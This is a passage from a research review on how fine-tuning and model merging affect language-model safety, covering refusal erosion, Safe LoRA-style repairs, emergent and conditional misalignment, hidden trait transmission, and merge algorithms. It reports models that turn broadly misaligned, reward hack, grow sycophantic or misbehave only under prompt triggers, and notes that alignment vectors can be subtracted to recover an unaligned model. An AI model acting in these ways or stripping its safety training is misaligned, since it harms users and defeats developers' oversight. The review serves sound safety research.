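The proof assumes that the two tasks depend on orthogonal inputs. It implies that LoRA should protect complex abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, better than simple ones. Consistent with this, LoRA gave a poor trade-off in the paper's 1.5-billion-weight chat model, which was tested on instruction following. But the larger chat models in Mou and colleagues' study kept their abilities, so the difference between reasoning and chat models can't fully explain the results. The paper's safety tests left out jailbreaks, so its scores cover only plain harmful requests.

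Whether full fine-tuning beats LoRA can depend on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small classifiers to label prompts as safe or unsafe. At preset learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2–3 percentage points. The gap closed when they chose both learning rates by the same search, which they did for one of their two model designs. On prompts like those in the training data, the small classifiers scored higher than a larger model that received only instructions. However, they also flagged 27–66% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts as unsafe, compared with 2–3% for the larger model.

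### Fine-tuning that weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when every training example is harmless. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports that training a LoRA adapter on ten harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests to at least 94% in all seven models tested.

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six models adapted to specialist subjects on 3,000 prompts, 500 each from biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The prompts were requests for help in misusing hazards named in regulations, such as explosives and controlled drugs, and a language model judged whether each answer broke a safety policy. The specialist models' violation rates ranged from 59.3% for ChemDFM, a chemistry model, to 91.5% for BioMistral, a biomedical one. Rates varied far more among general-purpose models, including 10.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode,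 20.4% for GPT-5, 54.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that specialist training may have weakened a model's existing tendency to refuse, or that developers may have started from a base model and given it too little safety training. The results can't separate these causes, because the study doesn't compare any specialised model with the model it came from. The choice of prompts may also have raised the rates for small models. Jiang and colleagues screened out prompts that failed to draw harmful answers from three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and at least two of the specialised models are built on its close relative Llama 3 8B. The figures are a good reason to test specialised models before use, but they don't establish that specialisation made these models unsafe.

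### Defences that constrain the adapter

Some researchers restrict what an adapter can change during training. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that such an adapter kept the rate of harmful answers close to its level before fine-tuning. Others repair the model afterwards, either by merging it with a safer one or by editing the adapter. Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, compares each layer's update with the direction in which alignment training had moved that layer, and replaces the updates that point elsewhere with their projections onto that direction. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, delete such updates altogether. Their method needs no further data or training:

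1. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from those of its aligned chat version: M = θ_chat − θ_base.
2. Compute P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, a matrix that keeps the part of an update lying in the directions that M can produce and removes the rest.
3. Measure how much of the adapter's update Δ lies outside those directions: d = ‖Δ − PΔ‖.
4. Subtract the average distance across layers from d and rescale the result by the spread of the distances. This gives each layer a score.
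5. Delete the adapter's updates in the ten layers with the highest scores, which returns those layers to the chat model's weights.

Step 4 uses the same average and spread for every layer, so the scores rank layers in the same order as d. Suppose M acts only along the first of two axes. An update (6, 3) projects to (6, 0), so d = 3, while (1, 2) projects to (1, 0), so d = 2. Safe Pruning LoRA would delete (6, 3) first, even though most of it points in the aligned direction. Safe LoRA uses the cosine between an update and its projection. This is 0.89 for (6, 3) and 0.45 for (1, 2), so Safe LoRA would replace (1, 2) first.

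The attention matrices in Llama 2 7B are square. If M is square and invertible, the formula for P gives the identity matrix, so PΔ equals Δ and every distance is zero. The method can therefore rank layers only if M has less than full rank or the software computes P approximately. M also reflects everything that chat training changed, including conversational style, so the "aligned direction" isn't purely about safety.

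Ao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 harmless ones, which were either dialogue summaries or general instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on their list.

| Model and harmless examples | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Safe Pruning LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 5.2% | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
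| Llama 3 8B, summaries | 6.6% | 23.5% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 7B, summaries | 9.3% | 70.5% | 33.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, instructions | 15.5% | 80.8% | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 7B, instructions | 25.6% | 85.3% | 16.4% | 14.3% |

The pruned Llama 2 model wrote summaries about as well as the ordinary LoRA model, scoring 30.9 against 31.0 on a measure of word overlap. The method also helped when all the fine-tuning examples were harmless, cutting the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 25.2% to 4.6%.

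The phrase list is a crude measure, because a harmful answer counts as safe if it contains the word "illegal". However, ratings by GPT-4 support the overall result. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), the ratings fell from 3.21 to 1.23 for Llama 2 trained on summaries.

It is less clear that the method finds the layers responsible. Deleting 5, 10, 15 and 20 layers from that Llama 2 adapter gave attack success rates of 7.9%, 6.9%, 7.6% and 8.6%. Each deletion makes the model more like the original chat model, so the rate should keep falling towards the original's 5.2%. Ao and colleagues did not compare their choice with ten layers picked at random, a test that would show how much the ranking contributes. The defence suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, since anyone who holds the weights can leave it out.

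### Emergent misalignment

A defence that preserves refusal wouldn't necessarily prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model still refuses harmful requests but misbehaves in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. No request mentioned security. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also began to answer some questions unrelated to code with claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal advice.

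Betley and colleagues measured the effect by sampling answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated the harm in every answer from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Because the researchers selected the eight questions, these rates aren't estimates of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

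Three controls narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned when the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. The code itself is therefore not enough either.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but without the broader misbehaviour.

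Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the training answers matters. Unrequested vulnerabilities suggest an assistant that wants to harm the user, whereas requested ones don't.

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also make a model misaligned. The researchers instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on 14,927 of the sequences. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. Other teams have produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in some cases with a single rank-one adapter.

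Betley and colleagues checked whether misalignment appears only after a model has mastered the narrow task, in which case a developer could stop training in time. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct after every ten steps of training. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. They had already begun to differ on the coding task, but the task score kept improving after step 40. Stopping there would avoid much of the misalignment but leave the task only partly learned, so the researchers doubt that early stopping is a simple cure.

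They also tested whether the effect depends on the alignment training that turns a base model into an assistant. A base model fine-tuned on code answers every question with more code, so they embedded their questions in a small web application. In this setting, base models trained on insecure code gave many misaligned answers, more than the assistant versions did. The effect therefore does not require alignment training. The size of the difference is uncertain, because a line of malicious code can count as either insecure code or misalignment. To limit this problem, the researchers raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked answers by hand.

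### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these experiments, a person who read the training examples could have seen that something was wrong. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used training data without such visible signs. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, had it produce data unrelated to the trait, filtered the data and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. After fine-tuning on lists of numbers written by a teacher told to love owls, students named the owl as their favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%.

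Teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. The teacher was GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, and the filter removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate for students of aligned teachers. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after removing wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. These students gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. The test questions asked for answers in a format similar to the training data, so the rates may be lower in ordinary conversation.

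Transmission depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. It generally failed between different models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share initial weights. A model that read the numbers in its prompt, without training on them, did not pick up the trait.

Cloud and colleagues prove that a small training step has this effect in any neural network. For a student that minimises squared error, the argument is short. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small step Δ_T = −η∇L_T to reduce its own loss L_T. Let J be the matrix of sensitivities of the outputs to the weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, so one imitation step of size ε moves the student by Δ_S = εJᵀJΔ_T. Then

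Δ_S · Δ_T = ε‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's update never has a component opposite to the teacher's. Because Δ_T points downhill on L_T, the student's loss on the teacher's task also falls, unless JΔ_T is zero. The imitation data need not concern that task. The argument covers only a small step from shared weights, so it makes transmission over a full training run plausible but does not guarantee it.

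So it isn't enough for a developer to check the content of training data that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues recommend also tracing where the data and models came from.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers increasingly train models on their own outputs. One such method, consistency training, rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts, and mostly needs no human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of it on 108 model organisms, models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. The flaws were reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring), emergent misalignment, reliance on misleading cues, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem).

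Five of the methods fine-tune a model on answers it wrote or selected itself. Another, activation consistency training, takes a prompt that contains a biasing cue and trains the model to bring its activations closer to the ones it has when the cue is removed.

| Flaw | Self-written answers: runs in which the flaw declined | Activation training: average change in the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
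| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to how stable each flaw is. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, whereas reward hacks varied widely, so training for agreement reinforced the template and disrupted the hacks. Their control experiment complicates this explanation, because training on one self-written answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs but left sycophancy almost unchanged. Training a model on its own answers may be enough to weaken its unstable flaws, while choosing or revising the answers entrenches sycophancy.

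The sycophancy result applies mainly to base models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama base models but fell by 0.2 points in their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers also tested for general harmful compliance, which none of the methods was meant to affect. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The researchers would have missed this increase if they had measured only the flaw they were trying to alter.

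### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Even a broad set of questions can miss misbehaviour that depends on how a prompt looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight standard questions both unchanged and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

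| Model | Standard format, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Earlier work had suggested that misalignment appears only when at least 75% of the code examples are insecure, but that threshold seems to reflect the standard questions more than the model itself. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the same question was about a fishing trip.

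After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, models that had learned to write insecure code passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. The control, in which the insecure code had a stated educational purpose, also seems less protective than it first did, because GPT-4.1 trained on that data showed significant misalignment when the test prompts included cues from the training prompts. The stated purpose limited where the misbehaviour appeared but didn't prevent it.

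Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. Drake and Eberstadt report that it cut emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B from 4.75% to zero on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues also got clean results on standard questions, but found that the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment later, as could harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning.

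Behavioural trials also do not explain why training on a narrow task can cause misalignment more broadly. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, produced about 19% misaligned answers. They propose that a small adapter can fit the insecure code more easily by learning a general "bad persona", whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the code alone. The learning rates also differed, so the number of trainable weights may not fully explain the difference.

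Fine-tuning might strengthen a persona the model already had, or it might wear away the effects of alignment training. Drake and Eberstadt point out that these two accounts predict the same answers from the model, so questioning it cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires measuring the model's activations and weights.

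## Trials of merging: whether safe behaviour survives combination

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can weaken behaviour it learned in earlier training. Merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models with a few minutes of arithmetic, might avoid this. For example, developers could merge one team's medical model with another team's model trained to refuse harmful requests. In trials, merging has often restored refusals to specialist models with little loss of performance. But it has also destroyed a safety skill that one of the parent models had, and such losses may not show up in average scores.

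### The main algorithms

The main algorithms differ in how they handle conflicts between task vectors. The weight in the earlier example is 0.50 in the starting model. Training on medicine raises it to 0.56 (+0.06), while training on law instead lowers it to 0.47 (−0.03).

| Algorithm | Merged weight |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.515 |
| Adding task vectors, multipliers of 1 | 0.53 |
| TIES, multiplier of 1 | 0.56 |
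| DARE with a drop rate of 90%, then addition | 0.50 (81% of the time), 1.10 (9%), 0.20 (9%) or 0.80 (1%) |

Plainly averaging two models halves the changes each gained from fine-tuning, whereas adding their task vectors keeps both changes in full. Ilharco and colleagues chose the multiplier for the added vectors by testing several values on held-out examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that their merge of eight image classifiers kept 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy, while one model trained on all eight tasks together reached 99.4%. It also notes that Ilharco and colleagues only speculated that task vectors add well because they are nearly perpendicular, and never tested whether adding them cleanly depends on this.

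TIES tries to settle conflicts instead of adding them up. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out its three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, set the smallest changes to zero, on the theory that they are mostly noise.
2. Choose signs: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the chosen sign, multiply by λ and add the result to the starting weight.

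In the example, the total is +0.03, so TIES keeps the medical change and discards the legal one. *TIES-Merging* (2023), which introduced the algorithm, reports better merged models across a range of settings. But the sign of the total matches that of the larger change, so if one model's changes are consistently larger, TIES will keep them in most conflicts.

DARE ("drop and rescale") removes some of the weight changes in each task vector before another algorithm combines the vectors. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, each remaining change becomes ten times as large, and two changes to the same weight are both kept only 1% of the time, so they rarely interfere. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that dropping 90% or even 99% of the changes from fine-tuning did not affect a model's abilities.

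Averaging over many weights helps to explain how a model can survive this. Suppose 4,096 changed weights make equal contributions to one neuron's input. Dropping and rescaling leaves the expected total the same, with a typical relative error of

√[p ÷ ((1 − p) × 4,096)]

which is about 5% at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. If the contributions partly cancel, the relative error is larger. Yu and colleagues also found that individual changes are usually within 0.002, far smaller than those in the example, so even tenfold rescaling moves a weight only slightly.

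SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line:

θ(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) ÷ sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) ÷ sin Ω] θ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights, and t runs from 0 to 1. If two lists have length 1 and lie at right angles, their plain average has length 0.71, but the SLERP midpoint still has length 1. Fine-tuned copies of one model are much closer together than that. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found that every layer of their fine-tuned models lay within about one degree of the base model. At angles this small the arc and the line almost coincide, and SLERP gave nearly the same results as plain averaging.

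### Subtracting an unwanted behaviour

Besides making GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make image classifiers forget tasks. For the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a control task, ImageNet, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by just as much but left accuracy on the unwanted tasks at 60.9%, so most of the forgetting came from the particular vector they subtracted.

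The method has worked less well on larger language models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction did not reduce toxicity effectively in Llama 2 7B, because the toxic task vector shares a component with task vectors for harmless skills. Removing enough of the vector to reduce toxicity also damaged reasoning and general knowledge. The paper estimates the shared component from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and novels, and subtracts only the rest of the toxic vector. This lowered toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

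Subtraction can also undo the fine-tuning that a developer wanted. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested RESTA, a 2024 method that subtracts the task vector of an unsafe model from a fine-tuned one. Training Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.0% and its rate of harmful answers from 14.2% to 22.1%. After subtraction, accuracy was 56.3% and the harmful rate 18.3%, so RESTA removed more than 90% of the gain in accuracy but less than half of the added harm. It did much better on Llama 2 7B, where harmful answers fell from 27.8% to 7.5% and accuracy fell only from 27.4% to 24.9%.

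These results fit Song and Zheng's view that aggressive subtraction often harms fluency, while cautious subtraction may leave the problem in place. They also warn that anyone who has the alignment task vector can subtract it from a safe model and recover an unaligned one.

### Adding alignment to a specialist

Companies often build specialist models by training a base model on medical or financial text, with little or no safety training. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues proposed a remedy called MergeAlign in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024). It takes a specialist and an ordinary chat model built on the same base, and adds both task vectors to that base in full:

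θ_merged = θ₀ + τ_domain + τ_alignment

The researchers applied this to medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B, taking the alignment from Meta's chat version, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Merging took three to four minutes on one GPU. They averaged scores on five tests in each specialism and used a second model to judge whether answers to 659 hostile prompts were safe. For comparison, they trained the specialist models on 7,000 human preference examples using LoRA and ORPO, a relative of DPO.

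| Model | Medical tests | Safe answers | Financial tests | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.6% | 22.6% | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Specialist | 61.4% | 29.7% | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.1% | 98.8% | 70.8% | 98.8% |
| Specialist after ORPO | 59.8% | 45.8% | 74.1% | 49.6% |
| SLERP merge | 62.2% | 92.3% | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 98.3% | 74.1% | 97.9% |

The merged models were almost as safe as the chat model and, on average, scored within half a point of the specialists. Scores on individual tests changed more. Accuracy on ConvFinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, fell from 74.4% to 67.6%, but a gain of nearly nine points on a test of sentiment in financial news offset the loss in the average.

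The specialist models also had little expertise to lose. The medical model beat the general chat model by only 3.3 points on average, and on questions from the US medical licensing exam the chat model did slightly better. Merging a much stronger specialist model would be a harder test.

The results also don't show that merging beats safety training in general, because the alignment vector carries all of Meta's safety training, whereas the ORPO models had only 7,000 examples. When Thakkar and colleagues trained every weight of the medical model instead of an adapter, the share of safe answers on their other safety test rose from 81.5% to 89.6%, though MergeAlign reached 99.7%. Merging lets developers reuse someone else's safety training with little compute.

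The SLERP merges were less safe, and Thakkar and colleagues suggest that interpolating all the weights caused interference. A simpler explanation is that much of the alignment update was missing, since the best SLERP merge took its middle layers entirely from the specialist and its outermost layers entirely from the chat model. MergeAlign also got worse when they reduced either multiplier below 1.

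In tests on Qwen2.5 7B models, MergeAlign made a coding specialist safer and barely affected its coding, but it made a mathematics specialist less safe and worse at mathematics. Randomly dropping half of each task vector, as in DARE, improved both scores but did not fix the problem. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. They did not test whether the mathematics vector was also much longer than the others, though the theory of merging suggests that this could matter.

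### Merging a model with its earlier self

If fine-tuning has weakened an aligned model's refusals, a developer can merge the model with the version from before fine-tuning. Farn and colleagues (2025) proposed this, and it needs no safety data. Averaging the two versions amounts to shrinking the task vector:

αθ_before + (1 − α)θ_after = θ_before + (1 − α)τ

At α = 0.5, the merged model is half as far from the original as the fine-tuned model is. The method can help only if moving back toward the original restores safety faster than it erodes the new skill.

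Djuhera and colleagues used the method as one of the baselines for their own, SafeMERGE. They fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and used a safety classifier to judge answers to harmful requests from the DirectHarm test set. Each cell for the GSM8K models gives accuracy, then the rate of harmful answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Merged with earlier self | SafeMERGE |
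|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7%, 5.0% | 27.4%, 27.8% | 25.9%, 9.5% | 27.0%, 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8%, 11.3% | 78.2%, 28.3% | 77.1%, 13.5% | 78.5%, 8.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.4%, 18.2% | 70.1%, 25.3% | 69.3%, 17.4% | 72.9%, 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6%, 14.2% | 77.0%, 22.1% | 65.7%, 17.7% | 78.4%, 10.1% |

If skill and harm both changed in proportion to the distance moved from the original model towards the fine-tuned one, a merge that kept 70% of the new skill would remove 30% of the added harm. Merging did better than that for all four models on both tasks. Llama 3.1 kept 74% of its gain in mathematics and lost 87% of the added harm. The advantage was small on GSM8K for Qwen2.5, which kept 50% of the gain and lost 56% of the added harm.

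The effect of such a merge on safety depends on its direction. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges chat models back towards their unaligned base models to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. As the share of base weights rose, scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base model's level, roughly 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, which suggests that the merge removed restraint without adding knowledge.

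The paper argues that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", but this is not guaranteed, because a merged model's behaviour need not lie between that of its parents. Models that are safe on their own can be unsafe once merged, so developers have to test the merged model itself.

### Merging only the layers that have drifted

SafeMERGE leaves most of the fine-tuned model alone and repairs only the layers that seem to have lost their alignment. It needs a second adapter, which Djuhera and colleagues trained on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers. The method then treats each layer as follows:

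1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's: V = W_chat − W_base.
2. Multiply the fine-tuning update Δ by C = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖, which emphasises the directions that alignment training changed most.
3. Compute the cosine between Δ and CΔ.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace Δ with a weighted average of Δ and the safety adapter's update. Otherwise keep Δ.

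SafeMERGE's results in the table are better than those of the simple merge on both measures. Its models were also less harmful than the original chat models in three cases out of four, so the method did more than restore lost alignment. It added safety training through a second adapter, which the simple merge lacks. SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, is a fairer comparison. On Qwen2 it cut harmful answers to 13.7%, against 8.2% for SafeMERGE, with almost the same accuracy. On Llama 2 the two methods tied at 7.5%.

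The cosine test cannot detect updates opposed to the alignment direction, although Djuhera and colleagues say it detects both orthogonal and opposed updates. Reversing the sign of Δ also reverses the sign of CΔ, so the angle between them stays the same. An update equal to V, which repeats the alignment training, therefore gets the same score as −V, which undoes it. The test measures whether fine-tuning changed a layer along the same directions as alignment training did, regardless of sign.

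The choice of layers still matters. When the researchers selected layers by distance instead of angle, Llama 3.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 42.1%, far below its level before any fine-tuning, and 17.4% of its answers were harmful. Of the methods they tried for combining the two adapters, plain weighted averaging was the most reliable. DARE was about as good, while TIES worked for Llama 2 on GSM8K but failed on PubMedQA and on the other three models.

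The evaluation covers direct requests but not jailbreaks. Scores on general tests barely changed, which Djuhera and colleagues take as a sign that the repair spared other abilities. For Llama 2 that is weak evidence, because the original model scored only 23.6% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, and a loss of ability would barely lower that score.

### Misalignment that spreads, and skills that vanish

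"One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch" (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. MergeAlign seems to contradict this, since it produced a safe model by merging a chat model with a medical model that gave safe answers only 29.7% of the time. The results may differ because the models were unsafe for different reasons. The medical model had never received alignment training, so its task vector was unlikely to oppose the alignment vector, whereas training a model to comply with harmful requests produces an update that directly opposes refusal.

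Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, for safety and merged them with equal weights. One copy learned from the CARES dataset to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and the other learned from WildJailbreak to refuse jailbreak attempts.

| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
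| Trained to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merged models refused most attacks but could no longer classify harm, so a developer who tested only refusal would have judged the merges successful.

The two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles (cosine 0.011), so the updates did not cancel. But in each layer, the refusal update was four to five times as long as the classification update, probably because the refusal model trained on 262,000 examples and the classifier on 9,000. At a ratio of 4.5 to 1, classification accounts for only about 5% of the squared length of the merged update. TIES made the imbalance worse. Where the two updates change a parameter in opposite directions, TIES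 keeps only one of the changes, and it kept the refusal change in 73.5% of those cases.

Choudhary and colleagues tested this diagnosis by training a new refusal model on 9,000 examples and merging again. The share of its weights that had changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%.

| Merge, equal training data | Harm level correct | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.5% | 58.8% |
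| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% |

Choudhary and colleagues interpret this as evidence that task vector length has a causal role, because DARE now preserved more classification and less refusal. The other results fit this interpretation poorly. A weaker refusal vector should have helped the classifier in the plain average, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 12.7% to 10.5%. The new refusal model was also worse at its own task, refusing 77.0% of attacks, so the experiment changed both vector length and refusal ability. Rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging would separate the two effects, but the researchers leave that for future work.

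Averaging alone may have ruined the classifier. An equal-weight average adds only half of the classification update to the original model, which may be too little to make a small model produce the right labels. Testing the original model with only that half added would show whether it is. Overlap between the two tasks' inputs may also have contributed. Updates add cleanly only when their tasks have separate inputs, and both of these models learned to respond to harmful prompts, one with a label and the other with a refusal.

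The paper's title says that refusal "overwrites" recognition, which is more than the test can show. Guessing among four equally common labels would score 25%, so a score below 13% suggests that the merged models often gave no valid label. A model that refuses to answer scores zero whether or not it has recognised the harm. Fine-tuning on a few examples, or a classifier trained on the activations, could show whether the merged models still distinguish the levels of harm internally.

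### Inside the merged models

Choudhary and colleagues also examined which of Gemma 3 1B's 104 attention heads each model needed. For each model, they replaced the activations of some heads with average values and looked for the smallest set of intact heads that left performance almost unchanged. The smallest sets they found had 76 heads for the classifier and 63 for the refusal model, with 46 in common. They then checked how many of the heads that only one parent needed were still necessary after merging.

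| Merge | Heads only the classifier needed (30) | Heads only the refusal model needed (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13 | 14 |
| SLERP | 20 | 12 |
| TIES | 13 | 13 |
| DARE with TIES | 18 | 5 |

SLERP and plain averaging produce almost the same model here, with nearly identical scores, yet the search kept 20 classifier heads for one and 13 for the other. That gap is a rough measure of noise, and it is as large as most of the differences that Choudhary and colleagues interpret. The first row seems to support the account in which refusal displaces classification, but it may also reflect noise. Choudhary and colleagues treat each set of heads as one valid solution among several.

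There is stronger evidence that heads can remain necessary after they stop performing their original function. Every merged model still needed between 49% and 65% of the classifier's heads, though none classified well. The merged models also depended on some heads that neither parent had needed. Averaging two circuits evidently does not leave both in place, so a researcher who had mapped the parents would still have to map the merged model.

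Other researchers use interpretability tools to carry out the merge itself. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents its input as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The aim is to combine the models' contributions where they overlap less. Adding a safety specialist to specialists in mathematics, code and general knowledge increased interference. The paper reports that its method improved the balance between tasks, but does not claim the best result on every measure.

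### What a developer optimises

Merging takes little enough compute that a developer can try hundreds of combinations and keep the best, which makes the choice of score important. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how the developers of *MediPhi*, a small clinical language model, merged five specialist medical models. An evolutionary search proposed merges using task arithmetic, TIES and a related method, and stopped after 500 evaluations. It favoured merges with higher average accuracy on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had written on 12 clinical topics. A search of this kind does not select for refusal, or for any other behaviour that the questions do not measure.

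Average accuracy can also miss damage to the text a model writes. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, merged by task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES to bring them closer to different human preferences. Some merged models produced local stretches of degenerate text even when their overall scores had improved. Multiple-choice tests would not reveal this because they require only a letter as an answer.

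### Combining models at run time

A developer can also combine two models while they run, without changing the weights of either. A well-aligned general model, called the guide, steers a specialist model as it generates text. This avoids interference between weights, and the two models don't need to share a starting model, but the developer has to run both.

The simplest guides influence the choice of each token. Nudging replaces the specialist's next token with the guide's whenever the specialist is uncertain, and BlendIn mixes the two models' probabilities. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) found two weaknesses in this approach. The specialist may be confident about a harmful answer, so the guide never intervenes. The guide can also interfere with the token that marks the end of an answer, so the specialist keeps writing after it has solved a problem correctly.

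Gan and colleagues measured the second problem on GSM8K with Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model. They called an answer buried if the correct number appeared in the text but was not the final value.

| Guide | End of answer suppressed | Correct answer buried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
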